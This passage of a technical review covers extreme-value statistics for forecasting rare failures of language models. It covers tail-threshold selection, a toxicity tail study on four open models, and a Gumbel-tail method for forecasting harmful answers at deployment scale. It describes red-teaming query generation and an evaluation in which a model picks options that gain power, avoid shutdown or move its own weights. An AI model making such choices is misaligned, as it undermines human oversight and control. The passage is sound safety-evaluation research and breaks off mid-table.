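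That precision comes from assuming a power law. *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (2026) explains that the error also has a bias term, A(m/k)/(1 − ρ). The function A measures how far the tail still is from a power law when k of the m scores are kept, and ρ, which is zero or negative, describes how quickly that gap closes. Statisticians have tried to estimate both and subtract the bias, but Belzile and Davison find that estimates of ρ are usually too noisy to be useful.

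The Hill estimator always gives a positive ξ, even when the tail is light. For exponential scores with a mean of 1, whose true ξ is zero, the top 5% give an average Hill estimate of about 0.26. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to about 0.07, although the shape of the tail hasn't changed. Shifting the scores doesn't change the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ. The Hill estimator also needs a positive threshold, and elicitation scores are negative for every probability below 37%. A developer could add a constant to make them positive, but the estimate would then depend on the constant.

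Rainfall estimates for Padova, Italy, show how much the choice can matter. Belzile and Davison used summer records from 1878 to 2016 to estimate the 100-year daily rainfall. With 14 ways of choosing the threshold for a GPD fit, the estimates ranged from 108 to 125 mm. With 21 other procedures, nearly all using the Hill estimator, they ranged from 48 to 348 mm. The narrow first range is only mildly reassuring, because a 100-year level lies within a 139-year record. The estimates of ξ behind it ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, a difference that matters much more in a forecast far beyond the data.

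### Finding a threshold by hand

The traditional procedure begins with a plot of the mean excess, the average amount by which scores above a level v exceed it. If the GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, the mean excess is

e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ)

for every v above u. This is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is flat for an exponential tail, rises by 0.25 per unit when ξ = 0.2, and falls by 0.17 per unit when ξ = −0.2. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight. The right-hand end is hard to read, since each point there averages only a handful of scores.

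Next, the analyst makes a parameter-stability plot by fitting the GPD at a series of thresholds, such as every percentile from the 80th to the 98th, and plotting the estimates of ξ with their confidence intervals. Above a valid threshold, ξ should stay constant, and so should σ − ξu, because the scale σ changes by ξ for each unit increase in the threshold u. Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees with those at all higher thresholds, allowing for sampling error.

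This plot can mislead in two ways. Every fit includes the highest scores, so neighboring estimates move together and a level stretch is weaker evidence than it looks. The intervals also widen as the threshold rises, so estimates can more easily appear to agree. The 154 flood peaks from the River Nidd in England are a well-known difficult case. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) shows that their estimated ξ falls from about 0.5 (a very heavy tail) at low thresholds to about −0.5 (a sharply bounded tail) at high ones.

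A stable plot doesn't show that the tail has reached its limiting shape. Normally distributed scores have ξ = 0 in the limit, but when Belzile and Davison fitted ten million exceedances from a normal distribution, they estimated ξ as −0.12 for both the top 10% and the top 5%, and −0.09 for the top 1%. An evaluation set of 2,000 is too small to detect such a slow drift. The fitted curves followed the true quantiles closely down to tail probabilities of about one in 10,000, so a fit whose ξ differs from the limiting value can still extrapolate moderately well beyond the data, but a forecast for a billion queries has to extrapolate much further.

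The third step is a goodness-of-fit test, commonly the Anderson–Darling test. It converts each excess to its cumulative probability under the fitted GPD. If the fit is right, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far they depart from an even spread, with extra weight near 0 and 1. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Bader, Yan and Zhang, 2016) measures how often the test detects data that do not follow a GPD.

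| Simulated data | Rejected with 100 exceedances | Rejected with 400 exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 28% | 98% |
| Equal mixture of GPDs with ξ = −0.4 and 0.4 | 24% | 80% |
| Equal mixture of GPDs with ξ = −0.25 and 0.25 | 11% | 33% |
| Equal mixture of GPDs with ξ = 0 and 0.4 | 10% | 11% |
| A true GPD with ξ = 0.25 | 5% | 6% |

With 100 exceedances, then, a pass is only weak evidence. The fourth row is the most worrying for forecasting. Half of its scores come from a much heavier tail, which would produce nearly all of the most extreme scores, yet the test rarely detects the mixture, even with 400 exceedances.

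Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold that passes all three steps. It is sensible to then repeat the forecast at neighboring thresholds to see how much it changes. Real distributions mostly change gradually from their middle to their tail, so there is no correct threshold, as Belzile and Davison conclude.

### Automated selection

Judging plots by eye is slow, and experts disagree about what they see, so many statisticians have tried to devise fixed rules for choosing the threshold.

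Murphy and colleagues score each candidate threshold by how well the GPD fits the data above it. They resample the excesses 100 times with replacement, fit a GPD to each resample, and compare the fitted quantiles with the resample's own quantiles at 500 evenly spaced probabilities. The score is the average absolute difference, and they choose the threshold with the lowest score. The score is high when the threshold is too low, because the GPD doesn't fit, and when it is too high, because fits to a few points vary so much between resamples.

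In four simulated cases with a known true threshold, an earlier change-point method's typical error in locating the threshold was 1.2 to 7.7 times as large as this method's. Three of the four cases had an abrupt jump in the data at the true threshold, which greatly helped this method. In the smooth case, its error was 0.53, against 0.63 and 0.54 for two other methods. Its advantage in that case was clearer for quantiles. At an extrapolation ratio of 100, its typical error was 3.0, compared with 4.5 and 5.6 for the other methods.

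Murphy and colleagues also checked how often 95% intervals contained the true quantile if the analyst treats the selected threshold as known.

| Simulated data | Extrapolation ratio | Threshold treated as known | Threshold reselected in each resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth case, 1,000 points | 1 | 83% | 95% |
| Smooth case, 1,000 points | 100 | 79% | 94% |
| Normal, 2,000 points | 1 | 75% | 87% |
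| Normal, 2,000 points | 100 | 51% | 76% |

The last column comes from resampling the whole data set and choosing the threshold again each time, which made the intervals about 50% to 70% wider. This brought coverage nearly back to the nominal 95% for the smooth case. It did not do so for normal data, because no threshold within the sample was high enough to remove the bias.

A second approach runs a goodness-of-fit test at every candidate threshold, starting from the lowest. Stopping at the first threshold that passes is risky because a weak test will eventually pass a bad threshold by chance. Bader and colleagues therefore used ForwardStop, which averages −log(1 − p) over the p-values so far and rejects every threshold up to the last point at which that average is below a set level, such as 0.05. In 1,000 simulated data sets where a correct rule would reject about 33 thresholds, ForwardStop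 rejected a median of 33, compared with 29 for stopping at the first pass. On winter rainfall data from 720 sites in California, Oregon and Washington, ForwardStop rejected every candidate threshold at 348 sites. A developer might find such a result inconvenient, but a rule that can reject every threshold is safer than one that always fits a tail.

Belzile and Davison advise against ForwardStop. Its theoretical guarantee does not hold because the tests share data, and in their simulations it led to lower thresholds. Bader and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion partly because they used a different baseline. They compared the rule with testing upwards until the first pass, while Belzile and Davison tested from the highest thresholds down. The second review also found that this kind of test is very sensitive to rounded data, because the software compares the data with unrounded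 simulations. Elicitation probabilities estimated by repeated sampling also move in steps, so they would cause the same problem.

The broadest comparison, also by Belzile and Davison, tested 18 automated procedures for choosing a threshold for GPD fits, using data sets of 2,000 points from 16 distributions. No procedure was best in every case, and many returned the lowest threshold available, the 80th percentile. The target was the score that one point in 1,000 exceeds, and a sample of 2,000 contains about two such points. The results are therefore weak evidence about which procedure would do best at an extrapolation ratio of a million.

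### A test on four language models

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether ξ distinguishes language models that look alike on simpler measures. Four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw out offensive language. The Detoxify classifier then gave each completion a toxicity probability.

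Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

1. Their mean scores are practically equal.
2. Their averages over the worst tenth of completions are practically equal.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the GPD for either model.
5. Neither estimate of ξ changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points.

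To count as a positive result, the pair also had to have non-overlapping 95% intervals for ξ and estimates of ξ that differed by more than 0.10.

An earlier pilot shows why the third check is needed. Zhou ran Qwen on 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to its internal representation of the input. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28, and both fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The standard error formula already gave reason to doubt the pilot's difference. With 100 exceedances per condition and ξ near 0.8, the difference had a standard error of about 0.25, nearly as large as the difference. The two confidence intervals also overlapped widely.

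The same formula shows how many exceedances a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

k = 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

Zhou gives these values for ξ near zero, with the top 5% of scores kept:

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
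| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These are minimums for an ordinary significance test, and Zhou's criteria were stricter. With about 1,500 exceedances per model, a true difference of 0.10 met both criteria in only about 46% of simulations, and a difference of 0.15 met them in about 90%.

#### Heavy tails on a bounded scale

On the probability scale, all four models at first appeared to have extremely heavy tails, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits. Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit, and refitted the tails.

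| Model | ξ on the probability scale, top 5% | ξ on the logit scale, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 |

A short calculation shows how a light tail on the logit scale can look heavy on the probability scale. Suppose that the logit L has an exponential tail, P(L > x) = C·exp(−x/b). When s is small, L is close to log s, so

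P(S > s) ≈ C·s^(−1/b)

which is a power law with ξ = b. When s is close to 1, the logit is almost identical to the elicitation score ψ, so the earlier result for ψ applies and ξ = −b. The same scores therefore look heavy-tailed at a low threshold and bounded at a high one. Most toxicity scores were tiny (in the pilot, even the worst tenth averaged about 0.02), so a fit to the top 5% largely describes the first range. Mistral-Nemo's estimates fit this pattern: 1.21 for the top 5% and −1.01 for the top 1%. Zhou attributes the negative value to scores piling up just below 1, where Detoxify gives very different offensive texts almost the same score.

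On the logit scale, with the threshold at the 99th percentile, the Anderson–Darling test did not reject the fit for any of the four models. Part of that improvement may come from the higher threshold, since the test has less power with 300 exceedances than with 1,500. The case for the logit scale is still strong, because the heavy tail estimated on the original scale was impossible.

#### One positive result at one threshold

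Zhou used the logit scores to compare all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. The comparison of Qwen with Llama-3.1-8B at the 97th percentile, where the estimates differed by 0.139, was the only one to meet the first four checks and both criteria for a positive result. An analyst who had looked only at that threshold could have reported the difference as a discovery, but it failed the fifth check because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at the neighboring thresholds.

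The two tails may still differ despite the rejection. By the large-sample formula, the difference of 0.139 is about three standard errors, so sampling error alone does not obviously explain it. The stability check is also strict for this amount of data. Moving from the 97th to the 99th percentile cuts the exceedances from 900 to 300. Even if the tail were exactly a GPD with ξ = 0, this move would change the estimate of ξ by more than 0.05 about 29% of the time, so two models with perfectly stable tails would both pass the check only about half the time. Zhou acknowledges choosing the tolerance by judgment rather than from theory.

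The main conclusion, that ξ did not separate the models, rests on very little evidence. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar enough means and worst tenths to be compared. At the 99th percentile, their ξ estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou had planned to use the 95th percentile on the probability scale and switched to the 99th on the logit scale after seeing the fits, though no pair met all the criteria at any of the five thresholds. Doubling the similarity tolerances made three pairs comparable, but the ξ estimates within each pair still differed by no more than 0.10.

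Using the 99th percentile as the threshold also weakens the test. It leaves 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 that the third check requires, and the fifth check would need an impossible fit at the 101st percentile. With 300 exceedances, two 95% intervals are separate only if the estimates differ by at least about 0.23. A true difference of 0.10 would therefore have produced a positive result about 6% of the time, compared with 46% in Zhou's simulations. The study is good evidence that careless tail estimates produce false findings, but it could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. Zhou also notes that no genuine difference in real model data has yet passed the checks.

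Zhou repeated the analysis with a second score, the average improbability of each completion's tokens according to Qwen. This score has no ceiling, but the Anderson–Darling test still rejected the GPD for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. The highest-scoring completions included fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers. Rescaling the score would not turn this mixture into a single smooth tail, so Zhou suggests either scoring one type of content at a time or fitting a model that allows for several tails.

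## Forecasting the worst query with a Gumbel tail

Ten exceedances are too few to estimate the shape parameter ξ precisely. Jones and colleagues instead assume that the elicitation score ψ has an exponential tail (ξ = 0), so they only need to fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. They call this the Gumbel-tail method because the maximum of many such scores follows a Gumbel distribution.

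### From ten scores to a forecast

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m evaluation queries and convert it to ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and give the i-th highest an estimated survival probability of i/(m + 1).
3. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
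5. Convert back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Jones and colleagues do not state the formula in step 2, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that it matches the points in their main figure. In step 4, Jones and colleagues mistakenly print a minus sign before b, where the line in step 3 requires a plus.

Substituting step 4 into step 5 gives −log p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a). This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n divides −log p(n) by the same factor.

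Suppose the fitted line puts the one-in-100 query at ψ = −1.8 and the one-in-1,000 query at ψ = −0.8. Their probabilities are 0.24% and 10.8%. The score rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in n, so −log p falls by a factor of e, or 2.72. The line has a = −2.30 and b = −8.75.

| Queries n | ψ(n) | −log p | Forecast p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | 6.05 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | −0.8 | 2.23 | 10.8% |
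| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 90% |

A developer with 1,000 test queries would find that the model refuses even the worst of them about nine times out of ten. The forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that gets a harmful answer three times out of four. (With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 99.96% instead of 44%.)

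The ten highest scores cover only one factor of ten in survival probability, from about 10/m to 1/m. At an extrapolation ratio of 1,000, the forecast extends the line by three more factors of ten.

### A threshold fit with the shape fixed at zero

The method is a peaks-over-threshold fit in different notation. When ξ = 0 and a fraction ζ of the scores exceeds the threshold u, the survival function above u is

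S(x) = ζ · exp(−(x − u)/σ)

Taking logarithms gives log S = −x/σ + (log ζ + u/σ), so a = −1/σ and b = log ζ + u/σ. Substituting these into step 4 gives ψ(n) = u + σ log(nζ), the same quantile formula as before. In the example, σ is 0.43.

Jones and colleagues depart from the usual procedure in two ways. First, they use least squares, whereas maximum likelihood would estimate σ as the average excess over the threshold. They also regress log survival on the score rather than the reverse, which makes the forecasts higher and contributes to a built-in bias. Second, they set the threshold by rank. Ten scores are the top 10% of an evaluation set of 100 but the top 1% of a set of 1,000, so a larger evaluation set shortens the extrapolation and also moves the fit further into the tail.

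### Three measures of risk from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. The forecast for it is p(n), the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n. The actual maximum varies from one deployment to the next, so even a correct line would not predict it exactly. If the line in the example were correct, the maximum among 10,000 queries would fall between 27% and 80% in nine deployments out of ten.

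The behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability p exceeds a chosen level τ. To calculate it, the developer converts τ to a score ψ and uses the line to compute exp(aψ + b). In the example, one query in about 14,700 has p above 50%, and one in 1.1 million has p above 90%. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about seven with p above 50%.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n queries once:

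1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw n random quantiles, look up each one in the evaluation data if it lies within their range, and use the fitted line if it lies beyond. There is also a shortcut for the average over many deployments, which is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the mean elicitation probability of all queries. If the line holds for every query with an appreciable p, the probability that −log p is below t is e^b · t^(−a). Integrating this against e^(−t) gives

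p̄ ≈ e^b · Γ(1 − a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. In the example, p̄ is about 0.043%. The aggregate risk is 35% for 1,000 queries and 98.6% for 10,000, even though the forecast for the worst of those 10,000 queries is only 44%. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 test queries would therefore have a 65% chance of seeing no failure at all.

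Aggregate risk depends less on extrapolation than worst-query risk does. About 43% of the expected failures in the example come from queries with p below 10.8%, which an evaluation set of 1,000 already covers. The formula counts one answer per query, so users who repeat a query add to the risk.

### Forecasts of harmful answers

The main experiments used the 19 questions about dangerous substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They then calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both would give one fixed harmful answer to each remaining query.

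The researchers divided the queries for each question into as many separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as possible, with 100 to 1,000 queries in each evaluation set and 10,000 to 90,000 in each deployment set. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all m elicitation scores, which makes −log p log-normal, and calculated the expected maximum of n draws from the fitted distribution.

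The error measure is the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual probabilities, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. For worst-query risk, the error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal method, or factors of about 50 and 250. The table gives the errors for each evaluation set size. The errors for worst-query risk are averaged over the nine deployment sizes.

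| Evaluation queries | Worst query, Gumbel-tail | Worst query, log-normal | Behavior frequency, Gumbel-tail | Behavior frequency, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 4.0 |

With 100 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail method had only a small advantage over the log-normal method in forecasting the worst query, and at a deployment size of 10,000 it was slightly less accurate. Its advantage grows with the size of the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because the top ten scores of a larger set are more likely to lie in the true tail.

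Most of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were closer than their average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, with 72% falling within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. In their summary, Jones and colleagues highlight a better result, in which 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

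The results for the largest deployments rest on few comparisons. For deployment sets of 50,000 queries or more, the 100,000 available queries provide only one pair of sets per question and model. Deployment sets of different sizes also share queries, so good results at 70,000 and 80,000 are not independent.

Underestimating risk is more dangerous for a developer than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. The benchmark for their forecast should arguably be 63%, because the highest of n scores exceeds the true one-in-n quantile that often. The method's 34% is below both benchmarks, so it tends to forecast too high.

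The behavior-frequency test instead used key-word probabilities, which tend to be higher than full-answer probabilities. Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random evaluation sets per question and set the threshold τ at five levels from 0.1 to 0.9. They made a forecast only if fewer than one query in m exceeded τ, so that an evaluation set would usually contain no such query. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of several thousand.

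Averaging the forecasts from all the random evaluation sets cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38, but the log-normal error only from 3.7 to 3.5. About half of the Gumbel-tail error came from random variation between evaluation sets, while nearly all of the log-normal error was systematic, which explains why the log-normal method did worse with more data. A developer with only one evaluation set can't average forecasts this way and has to accept the larger error of a single forecast.

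For aggregate risk, the errors with 1,000 evaluation queries were 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the log-normal method. The simulated deployments had up to 500,000 queries, but Jones and colleagues drew them repeatedly from the same 100,000, so even the largest deployments contained no query riskier than the worst of those 100,000.

### Sampled answers

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test that counted harmful answers in any wording, using answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 10,000 queries per question and included only cases where every query in a first batch of 100 had an elicitation probability below 0.5. Evaluation sets again had 100 to 1,000 queries, but deployment sets had only 1,000 to 10,000.

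The Gumbel-tail method forecast worst-query risk with an average log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in deployment, the Gumbel-tail method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues do not report how often it forecast such a rise when none occurred, which a developer would need to know before delaying a release because of a warning.

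Much of the tenfold gap between the log errors for sampled answers (0.17) and fixed answers (1.7) could come from the scale, since the same error in ψ produces a far larger log error when p is tiny. The probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny, while some queries in the sampled-answer setting succeeded more than half the time.

### Choices between two actions

Jones and colleagues also tested whether a developer could forecast misaligned choices by assistants set up for different jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that define an assistant's role), covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. The same model then answered 107 two-choice questions under these instructions. The misaligned option gave the model more power in 41 questions, let it avoid shutdown in 33, and had it move its own weights or other important information elsewhere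 in 33. The system prompts served as the queries, and p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

| Worst-query forecast | Absolute error, Gumbel-tail | Absolute error, log-normal | Log error, Gumbel-tail | Log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Questions where no evaluation prompt reached p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
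| Scores combined over ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The first row is the main result, but it includes questions for which some system prompt in the evaluation set had already made the misaligned choice likely, and a developer would not need a forecast to discover those. In the second row, the absolute error is nearly three times as large, and the Gumbel-tail method has a smaller advantage over the log-normal method. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods performed about equally well.

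For behavior frequency, with τ = 0.5, the Gumbel-tail method was still clearly more accurate, with log errors of 1.05 and 4.10. It underestimated the worst-query risk for single questions in only 24% of cases, so it again tended to forecast too high.

### Dividing a red-teaming budget

The forecasts can also help red-teamers, who search for queries that make a model misbehave. In one experiment, a red-teamer wanted the highest elicitation probability for a fixed budget and could generate queries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jones and colleagues assumed that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much, so the same budget might buy 5,000 queries from Sonnet or 50,000 from Haiku. The red-teamer fitted a line to a small sample of queries from each model and chose the model with the higher forecast.

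Across 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues do not report how often always picking the same model would have been right in those cases, so it is unclear how much of the 79% is due to forecasting skill.

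They did find that the forecasts were slightly too high and that the excess grew with the length of the extrapolation. This probably favors the cheaper model, because with equal samples its line has to extend 10 to 100 times further, which would inflate its forecast more.

### Is the tail really Gumbel?

The limit theorem allows three kinds of tail, and the choice among them has a large effect on the forecast. The table shows how the worked example changes as ξ varies on the ψ scale, with the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 queries held fixed.

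| Shape ξ | Forecast p at 10,000 queries | Forecast p at 100,000 queries | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 31% | 45% | 67% |
| 0 | 44% | 74% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 96% | 100% |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these three rows, so the case for ξ = 0 needs other support. Jones and colleagues rely on an analogy with training, which also motivates the double logarithm. The training loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, and taking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimization, so they reason that −log(−log p) of the best query might rise linearly with log n.

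The analogy is suggestive but weak. Each training step builds on the previous one, while random queries are drawn independently, so the maximum rises only because there are more draws. Training loss is also an average over a huge amount of text, not the loss on a single best case. Many training laws include a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much computation is used. A floor on −log p would keep p below some maximum less than 1, which is the bounded case in the first row of the table. Jones and colleagues present the relationship only as a possibility and leave testing the fit of the different extreme-value distributions to later work.

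Even if the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, log survival may not be a straight line over the forecast range. For normally distributed scores, it keeps bending downwards. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore list as a separate assumption of the method that the tail is log-linear out to the deployment size.

This also limits what we can learn from the comparison with the log-normal method, which assumes normally distributed scores, for which ξ is also zero. Its poor results show that ordinary scores are a bad guide to the highest ones, but they are not evidence for a Gumbel tail over a heavy or bounded one. A GPD fit that estimates ξ from more exceedances would have been a more informative comparison.

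The theorem and the data also differ in the probabilities they cover. The limit concerns the highest scores the distribution can produce, which means p close to 1 if ψ has no upper bound, but most of the probabilities in the fixed-answer tests were far below 1. For worst-query risk, the average absolute error was below 0.02 for both methods despite log errors of about 2, which can happen only if nearly all the probabilities were small. The ψ scale also compresses small probabilities. The rise from 10^(−20) to 10^(−10) takes up 0.7 units, while the rise from 0.5 to 0.99 takes up 4.2. A straight line through tiny probabilities is an observed pattern, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same slope near p = 1.

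The sampled-answer and two-choice tests came closer to the top of the scale. Jones and colleagues plotted the highest quantiles from the sampled answers and found that many, but not all, followed the expected line. That supports the method over the range they measured, but someone judging the plot by eye could easily miss a ξ of 0.2 or −0.2.

Zhou estimated ξ directly for a related score by fitting the top 1% of toxicity scores on the logit scale. The 95% intervals for ξ included zero for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but were entirely negative for Llama-3.1-8B (−0.217 to −0.013) and Mistral-Nemo (−0.273 to −0.088), which suggests a bounded tail for those two models. If ψ behaved the same way, a straight line would eventually forecast too high for them. However, the logit is nearly identical to ψ only for probabilities close to 1, so these estimates do not settle whether ψ has a bounded tail.

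From 1,000 evaluation queries, the worst-query tests extrapolated by just under two orders of magnitude. Forecasting for a billion queries would require six, though Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts at the scale of billions need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They leave uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to future work.

### Evidence from newer models

Jones and colleagues tested only models from 2024. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is Schwarzer and Niekum's test of eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 English prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the answer begins with a word from a list of offensive terms. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 44 prompts, forecast the highest score in larger sets, and repeated this 200 times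 for each configuration.

For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual highest probability was 8 to 46 times the forecast for the six Qwen3 models and 5 to 246 times the forecast for the five Gemma 3 models. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

Errors of this size are not unusual for the method. With 100 evaluation queries, the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by a factor of about 100 on average, though unlike these, they were more often too high. The newer models are one possible reason for the difference. Another is that ten scores out of 44 are the top 23%, which is hardly a tail. A third is that WildChat users wrote their prompts for many different purposes, while a single set of instructions produced all the queries for each question in the misuse experiments.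 Scores from such uniform queries are more likely to form one smooth tail.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the forecast error depended on the size of the evaluation set. Using a similar offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen3 model, they forecast the highest score in deployments ten times larger than the evaluation set. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The model and the collection of prompts were the same each time, so a developer could not have relied on the direction of the error at one size to correct forecasts at another.

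The fitted line may depend on the prompts as much as on the model. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the power law may mainly reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset. Jones and colleagues' red-teaming experiment fits this view, since they found different lines for queries written by Sonnet and by Haiku. A forecast therefore applies to a particular model and source of queries, and a developer cannot reuse the slope for a different source.

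Better measurements of p would at least remove the reliance on fixed answers. Angell and colleagues propose using their importance-sampling estimates in the Gumbel-tail method, but they did not test this. Pernice and Aranguri tested another way to need fewer samples, using Qwen3-4B. They mix the model's next-token scores with those of a copy whose refusals have been disabled, and measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share grows, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

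Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The goal was to identify the ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. The test measured how well the estimates separate these requests from the rest, but a Gumbel-tail fit needs accurate values of p. A forecast based on these estimates would also combine two extrapolations, from the mixtures to the original model and from the test queries to the deployment queries.

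## Putting an interval on a far extrapolation

Jones and colleagues give each forecast as a single number, without an interval, but the interval can be wide. In the worked example for the Gumbel-tail method, the forecast from the ten highest of 1,000 scores is that the one-in-a-million query has an elicitation probability of 90%. If the tail is exponential and the developer estimates its scale σ as the average of ten excesses over the one-in-100 level, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.59 to 2.09 times the estimate. The corresponding interval for the forecast is 56% to 99.9%.

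That range reflects error in only one fitted parameter. The choice of threshold and the choice of tail family add further doubt. So does the chance variation in the highest score from one deployment to the next. (No interval computed from the evaluation scores covers error from a hidden group that the evaluation set missed.)

### How far an error in ξ carries

In the earlier example, a developer who kept the top 5% of 2,000 scores had 100 exceedances and, at ξ = 0, a 95% interval for ξ of about −0.2 to 0.2. For the one-in-a-million level, an extrapolation ratio of 500, nζ is 50,000 and the quantile formula gives

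Q(n) − u = (σ/ξ) · [50,000^ξ − 1]

At ξ = 0.2, 50,000^ξ is 8.71, so the level is (8.71 − 1)/0.2 = 38.5 times the scale σ above the threshold. At ξ = −0.2, 50,000^ξ is 0.115 and the distance is 4.4σ. At ξ = 0, the distance is σ log 50,000, or 10.8σ.

The developer may care more about a fixed level, such as the score at which an answer counts as a failure. If that level is 10.8σ above the threshold, the fraction of queries beyond it is

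0.05 · [1 + 10.8ξ]^(−1/ξ)

At ξ = 0.2 the bracket is 3.16, so the fraction is 0.05/3.16⁵, or about 160 in a million. At ξ = −0.2 no score can be more than 5σ above the threshold, so the fraction is zero.

The highest score also varies between deployments. The probability that it stays below x is about exp(−nS(x)), which is 2.5% when nS(x) = 3.69 and 97.5% when nS(x) = 0.025. In 95% of deployments of a million queries, the maximum therefore falls between the level that one query in 271,000 exceeds and the level that one in 39.5 million exceeds. The table gives distances above the threshold, with σ held fixed.

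| Shape ξ | One-in-a-million level | 95% range for the highest of a million scores | Queries per million beyond 10.8σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.4σ | 4.3σ to 4.7σ | 0 |
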